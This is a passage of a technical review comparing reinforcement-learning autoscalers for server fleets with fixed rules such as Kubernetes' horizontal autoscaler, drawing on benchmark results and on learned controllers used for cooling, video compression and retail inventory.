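An operator can use the cost of switching to calculate how long to wait before turning a server off. Suppose turning a server off and on again costs 3, and keeping it idle costs 1 per period. If the operator turns the server off after three idle periods, the total cost is at most twice what it would be with perfect foresight. When demand returns within three periods, the only cost is the idle time, the same as under the best plan. When demand returns later, the total is 6, with 3 for idling and 3 for switching, while turning the server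 off at once would have cost 3.

Minghong Lin, Adam Wierman and colleagues extended this idea to whole fleets in 2011, with a method called lazy capacity provisioning. In each period, the method uses demand so far to calculate two fleet sizes. One is where the cheapest plan would have ended if turning servers on cost money but turning them off were free, and the other is where it would have ended if the reverse were true. These two sizes are the edges of a dead band that moves with demand. If the current fleet size is within the band, the method leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it changes the size just enough to reach the nearer edge.

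They proved that the total cost is at most three times that of the best plan made with full knowledge of future demand. The proof requires convex running costs, meaning each extra server helps no more than the one before. A factor of three is a weak guarantee for an operator whose best bill is 4.6, but it holds for any pattern of demand and requires no forecast. The result also assumes the operator puts a price on lateness, so it doesn't guarantee that late requests will stay under 4%.

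### Penalising differences between actions

Mysore and colleagues reduce switching by changing how the policy trains and leaving the reward alone. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), maximises

J(π) − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S,

where J is the usual training objective and the two λs are fixed weights. L_T is the distance between the actions that the policy chooses in two consecutive states. L_S is the distance between its actions in a state and in a slightly altered copy of that state, with random changes about as large as the expected measurement noise. The first term discourages abrupt changes over time, and the second discourages the policy from reacting to noise. According to *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a follow-up study, the first had much more influence on smoothness in the CAPS experiments.

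On a real drone, CAPS reduced power consumption by almost 80% compared with an earlier learned controller that used a carefully tuned reward. Mysore and colleagues also tested it on four simulated tasks with four algorithms, training 11 controllers for each combination. The controllers became smoother on average in every combination, but some combinations lost reward because the controllers took longer to reach their goals. On a pendulum task, three of the four algorithms lost between 13% and 29% of their reward. On a four-legged robot task, all four gained reward. A slower response may be acceptable for a pendulum, but an autoscaler that responds more slowly will serve more requests late at the start of a surge.

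The CAPS penalty can also be zero while a fleet keeps changing size. If the action is the change in fleet size, a controller that adds one server every period always takes the same action. In that case, the penalty should apply to the fleet size itself. A penalty on differences between average commands can also be zero when a random policy keeps switching. The server mixture chooses four servers with probability 40% in every period and five otherwise, so its average command is always 4.6 and the penalty is zero, but the fleet changes in 48% of periods.

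### A "stability-aware" autoscaler

*Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling* puts its remedy outside the learner. The study describes a reward that penalises violations, excessive scaling and unstable behaviour, but the formula it gives is

r = 1.0 × processor use − 2.0 × violation,

where "violation" is 1 if the response time exceeds four seconds and 0 otherwise. The formula contains no charge for changing the number of replicas, and the study counts those changes only afterwards, when it evaluates the controller. Because the reward rises with processor use, it favours the smallest fleet that just avoids a violation. At that point a small rise in demand calls for another replica and a small fall makes it unnecessary, so frequent switching is what one would expect.

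A separate rule then smooths the changes. Every 60 seconds, it calculates how many replicas the predicted workload needs and moves the replica count 60% of the way to that number, rounded to a whole number. The table gives the reported results with and without this rule.

| Measure | Learner alone | Learner with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling changes | 3,785 | 2,488 |
| Violations | 17.71% | 11.81% |
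| Processor use | 47.26% | 52.23% |
| Replica restarts | Not reported | 1,246 |

Smoothing appears to have cut the number of changes by 34% and improved service, but the cause of the improvement is unclear. If the fleet is one replica short, 60% of the gap rounds up to a whole replica, so the rule makes the full change. If it is three short, the rule adds two and then one, where an unsmoothed controller could add all three at once. The 60% factor can prevent a change only when the calculated requirement is a fraction and the gap is less than about 0.83. The longer interval between changes may have mattered more, since the system takes readings every 30 seconds. The formula for the required number of replicas uses only the predicted workload, not the learner's chosen action, so the forecast may also have replaced some of the learner's decisions.

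The baselines raise further doubts because they differ between comparisons. The study attributes the figures for the learner alone to a double deep Q-network in one comparison and to an ordinary deep Q-network in another. The threshold-based autoscaler makes 3,139 changes with 19.68% violations in one comparison, but 2,974 with 13.21% in another. The study also lists only one random seed, so readers can't judge how much the results would vary between training runs.

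All these results come from a simulation in which new replicas start instantly, so they don't test the rule against start-up delay, one of the main causes of flapping. In the earlier example of an autoscaler that ignores pending orders, correcting 60% of the gap would make the swings die out if orders took two periods to take effect, but grow if they took four.

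## Do learned controllers beat well-tuned rules?

The last section discussed fixed rules mainly as a way to steady a learned controller. If a fixed rule can run the system just as well on its own, an operator who uses a learned controller risks reward hacking and unstable training without any benefit.

In the server example, the best policy costs 4.6 when switching is free, compared with 5 for always running five servers, so learning can reduce the cost by at most 8%. An engineer who knows these numbers can also write the timetable by hand. Learning is more useful when demand changes in ways that are hard to write down.

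### The Kubernetes rule

A learned autoscaler's usual rival is the one built into Kubernetes. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, a page of the project's documentation, gives the rule as

desired replicas = current replicas × (current processor use / target use),

rounded up to a whole number. The autoscaler applies it every 15 seconds by default. If four replicas are 90% busy and the target is 60%, it asks for six. It makes no change while the ratio in brackets is within 10% of 1, and a stabilisation window delays removals.

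The rule also allows for start-up time. Suppose the two new replicas aren't ready at the next check and the first four are still 90% busy. The autoscaler counts the new ones as idle, which brings the average down to 60%, so it doesn't add any more replicas.

The operator balances cost against service by choosing the target for processor use, since a lower target keeps more capacity in reserve. Nobody has to set a penalty for late requests, and the rule can't learn to save money by refusing requests. Processor use is still a proxy, though. If each replica accepts only a limited number of connections, requests can queue while the processors are nearly idle, and the rule won't add replicas.

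*VERA* (2026), a study of memory scaling for scientific computing, gives the usual argument for learned controllers, which is that threshold rules react only after use has crossed a limit, need tuning by someone who knows the application, and adapt poorly to changing demand. Arabnejad, Pahl and colleagues (2017), in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Fuzzy Cloud Auto-Scaling*, also noted that a threshold rule performs only as well as its thresholds. But they compared two learned autoscalers only with each other, so their study can't show whether either beats a rule with good thresholds.

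### Six algorithms against one rule

Zhang and colleagues designed their benchmark, RLScale-Bench, to make that comparison. They trained each of the six algorithms five times, with different random seeds, in the simulator described in the first section. Each training run lasted 50,000 steps, with traffic that varied between 30 and 250 requests a minute. They then tested eight controllers on this "variable" traffic and five other patterns: the six trained ones, the Kubernetes rule at a 70% target, and one that acted at random. With five seeds, this made 240 test runs of one simulated hour each.

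Each violated step adds a penalty of 1, and each replica adds 0.01 per step, so running an extra replica for all 240 steps of the one-hour test adds 2.40. This lowers the total penalty only if the replica prevents at least three violated steps.

Zhang and colleagues excluded two closely related algorithms, DDPG and TD3, because they missed the target too often. Among the remaining controllers, the rule was the cheapest on all six patterns. The table shows the extra cost, relative to the rule, of PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages some randomness during training.

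| Traffic | Rule: violations | PPO: violations | PPO: extra cost | SAC: violations | SAC: extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 41% | 0 | 64% |
| Periodic | 0 | 0 | 36% | 0 | 60% |
| Gradual rise | 0 | 0 | 18% | 0 | 30% |
| Variable | 10.8 | 12.6 | 13% | 1.9 | 28% |
| Bursty | 30.0 | 13.7 | 24% | 8.1 | 48% |
| Flash (sudden tripling) | 15.0 | 19.1 | 43% | 18.9 | 86% |

On the first three patterns, the rule never missed the target, so the learned controllers only added cost. On bursty traffic, PPO cut violations by 54% but raised cost by 24%.

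The rule adds replicas slowly in a surge because the simulator caps reported processor use at 100%. With a 70% target, the rule can ask for at most 43% more replicas at a time, rounded up. When flash traffic jumps from 80 to 240 requests a minute, the rule goes from one replica to two under the printed formulas, then to three at the next decision. PPO can add two at once, yet it had more violations than the rule on this pattern. Its count varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 17.8, so the difference may be due to chance.

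The comparison on bursts and flashes may be unfair to the learned controllers, which never trained on them, because an operator who expected them would include them in training. But PPO also did slightly worse than the rule on the variable traffic it had trained on, with more violations and a higher bill. SAC did much better there but cost 28% more than the rule.

Whether the extra replica time is justified depends on how much harm a violation does. Based on the reported costs, PPO used about 130 more replica-steps than the rule during the bursty hour and prevented about 16 violated steps. That is about eight extra replica-steps, or two minutes of one replica, per prevented violation. The reward penalizes a violation as much as 100 replica-steps, so PPO scores well above the rule on bursty traffic. By the same calculation, SAC outscores the rule on variable and bursty traffic, while the rule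 outscores both SAC and PPO on the other four patterns.

### Why the cheapest controller doesn't count

DDPG's bill was even lower because it ran a single replica regardless of traffic. As the first section explained, this was due to failed training, not reward hacking. The test scores support this explanation. On bursty traffic, DDPG's reward before rescaling was about −127, compared with about −35 for the rule.

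TD3, whose continuous output also has to be converted into whole replicas, seems to have settled on too few replicas in some training runs and too many in others. On every changing traffic pattern, its average violation count is 60% of DDPG's, and its average cost is the same on all six patterns. These averages and their spreads are consistent with three runs that settled on one replica and two that settled on about ten. The same kind of failure can thus produce a controller that serves customers poorly or one that wastes money, and TD3's averages don't describe either outcome.

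DDPG's policy happened to work well on constant traffic. It averaged 0.9 violations and cost half as much as the rule, so it scored higher. At 100 requests a minute, one replica is 75% busy, just above the rule's 70% target, so the rule ran two. With a target of 85%, it would usually have run one.

### What the benchmark leaves open

Zhang and colleagues call their rule calibrated because its settings match common production practice, but they tested only one target, 70%. Lowering it to 56% would enlarge the fleet by roughly a quarter, which would add about as much cost as PPO did on bursty traffic. The benchmark doesn't show whether this would prevent as many violations as PPO did. If it would, the operator could get the same improvement by changing one setting.

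The rule as printed also leaves out the 10% tolerance and the delay before removals. With the delay, replicas added for one burst would often still be running when the next one came, which would raise the rule's cost and probably reduce its violations.

Like the violation counts that exceed the number of steps in a test, some of the costs can't be right as reported. At the stated price of $0.01 per replica per step, one replica costs $2.40 for the hour, but the results list a total of $0.0011 for DDPG's single replica. The percentages above still hold if every cost is wrong by the same factor. The latency formula gives 466 milliseconds, below the limit of 500, even when one replica handles 300 requests a minute. The violations must therefore come from errors, or from an extra slowdown under overload for which the paper gives no formula.

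Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their training was short and that a simulated service may not behave like a production cluster. Their results are good evidence that a standard learning algorithm with default settings doesn't automatically beat a simple rule, but weaker evidence about what a carefully trained controller could do.

### Evidence from other industries

Khilji and colleagues reported that companies don't use learned controllers at scale to manage computing services, so the best evidence for learning comes from other applications, such as Luo and colleagues' cooling trials. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues trained a controller to compress video (*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, 2022). Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues used reinforcement learning to order stock at Amazon (*Deep Inventory Management*, 2022), and Xie, Hao and colleagues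 did so at Alibaba (*DeepStock*, 2026).

| Study | How it handled the two goals | Baseline | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Minimise energy, with limits on comfort and equipment | Trane's rules | Alternate days for three months at each of two sites | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Mandhane and colleagues | Maximise picture quality, with a limit on bitrate | The standard method in a widely used encoder | 3,062 stored clips | 6.28% fewer bits at equal measured quality |
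| Madeka and colleagues | Both goals in money | The existing ordering policy | 10,000 products, assigned at random, for 26 weeks | About 12% less stock, no significant change in revenue |
| Xie and colleagues | Weighted sum of stockouts and time in stock | The previous policies, some of them learned | Actual results for April 2025 against a simulation of the previous policies | Stock held for one or two days less, with no clear change in stockouts |

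The cooling trials have the strongest baseline, because Luo and colleagues tuned Trane's rules before the test began. They also compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads, and left out the two hours after each change of controller. Every five minutes, the learned controller generated about 100,000 permitted actions, and a group of neural networks predicted each action's energy use and its effect on comfort and equipment. The controller discarded actions likely to break a limit, with a margin for uncertainty, and usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. Luo and colleagues used limits because it was very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment ran close to capacity and the controller had fewer choices.

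The video controller decides how coarsely to compress each frame, and must keep the file within a target size. Mandhane and colleagues first tried a Lagrange multiplier, but each video and target needed a different value, and the method was hard to train and didn't give reasonable results. They instead rewarded the controller for doing better than its earlier attempts, using a running average of quality and excess bitrate for each video and target. If the new attempt and the average both meet the target, the controller earns 1 for better quality than the average and −1 for worse. Otherwise it earns 1 for a smaller excess than the average and −1 for a larger one.

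The version in the table adds a small preference for lower bitrates. It exceeded the target in 16% of cases, compared with 64% for the standard method. But its reward measured quality by pixel error, and the 6.28% saving is based on the same measure. On VMAF, which is designed to reflect what viewers perceive, the saving was 1.88%. A gain can shrink when researchers switch to a measure the controller didn't train on, though this isn't reward hacking, since the videos didn't get worse. The test also used stored clips instead of a live video service.

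### Why inventory suits learning

Madeka and colleagues' reward is the money received from sales minus the money spent on stock. A missed sale loses revenue and excess stock ties up cash, so the designer doesn't need to choose a weight between the two. The reward has no term for a disappointed customer who never comes back.

They trained on past records, assuming that a retailer's orders don't influence demand, prices or delivery times. This let them use each record to estimate how any other ordering policy would have done. Sales figures don't reflect demand while a product is out of stock, so they estimated it from how often customers viewed the product's page. An autoscaler's designer has a harder task, because slow responses can make users retry or leave, which changes the traffic.

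*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports a 15.2% reduction in inventory for the same trial. It also reports that inventory rose by 11.1% and 3.3% in two later trials of controllers trained on a more general model of how orders arrive. More stock can be better if it brings in enough extra sales, so the inventory level alone doesn't show which controller was better.

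Xie and colleagues used the algorithm that failed on Kubernetes, DDPG. At Alibaba it orders continuous quantities in training, where rounding to whole units matters much less than it does for a fleet of one to ten replicas. They also built a textbook rule into the controller:

order = target stock level − stock on hand and on the way,

or zero if the result is negative. The network chooses the target and the formula accounts for pending orders. A second change makes the target a combination of recent and forecast demand, with coefficients chosen by the network. In tests on past data, DDPG without either change had a stockout rate 10.1 percentage points higher and held stock for 6.1 days longer than DDPG with both.

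The same idea can go into training as a penalty. According to Xie and colleagues, *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) penalises a policy that lacks properties that theorists have proved the best policy has. The controller in *Learning to Remember* is another such hybrid, as it adjusts the target of Kubernetes' built-in rule. But it also limits incoming requests, so the reward has to count any requests it turns away.

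Since October 2025, Alibaba has used the new controller for all the stock it manages on its Tmall shopping site, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. In a pilot in July 2024, the time in stock fell by 9.5 days compared with other products, but the company had picked products with serious inventory problems, which often improve anyway because part of their trouble is temporary. The later rollout covered nearly all products and cut the time in stock by one or two days compared with a simulation of the previous policies. Xie and colleagues estimate that the controller saves about 13.3 million yuan a year.

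Some of those previous policies were also learned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning. The reward also has a common weakness, in that it records only whether each day ended in a stockout. A day when one customer goes unserved counts the same as a day when 500 do. Xie and colleagues chose this measure partly because they couldn't observe unmet demand directly.

Learned controllers also need continuing staff and computing time, which these results leave out. Alibaba's earlier learned system needed a dedicated team of scientists, while its conventional one needed engineers and one or two scientists. The new system uses one model for all products, which reduces the work, but the company still aims to retrain it every six weeks or so. Testing one set of training options took about 24 hours.

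### A fairer comparison

To settle the question for server fleets, researchers would have to give the Kubernetes rule and the learner the same past traffic and the same amount of tuning. They could run the rule at many targets, minimum fleet sizes and removal delays, and train the learner with many penalty weights or lateness limits. They would then plot cost against lateness for both on new traffic. If the learner is cheaper at the same lateness, by more than its results vary between training runs, it has found something the rule's settings can't provide.

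Testing two more controllers would show where any advantage of the learned controller comes from. One is the same rule with a traffic forecast added, since much of the benefit on bursty traffic may come from acting early. The other is a learner that can only adjust the rule's target. If either performs as well as the full learner, the operator can get the same benefit from a controller with less room for reward hacking.

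The last step would be a live trial that alternates between the controllers by day, as Luo and colleagues did. A backlog left by one controller could affect the next one's results, so the researchers would have to exclude the period after each change. They should also measure harms that the reward leaves out, such as refused requests, as in the comparison of weights and constraints proposed earlier. The cost of each controller should include the staff and computing time it needs. A learner that saves 5% may cost more to maintain than it saves on a small fleet, but on a very large fleet the savings could pay for a whole team.
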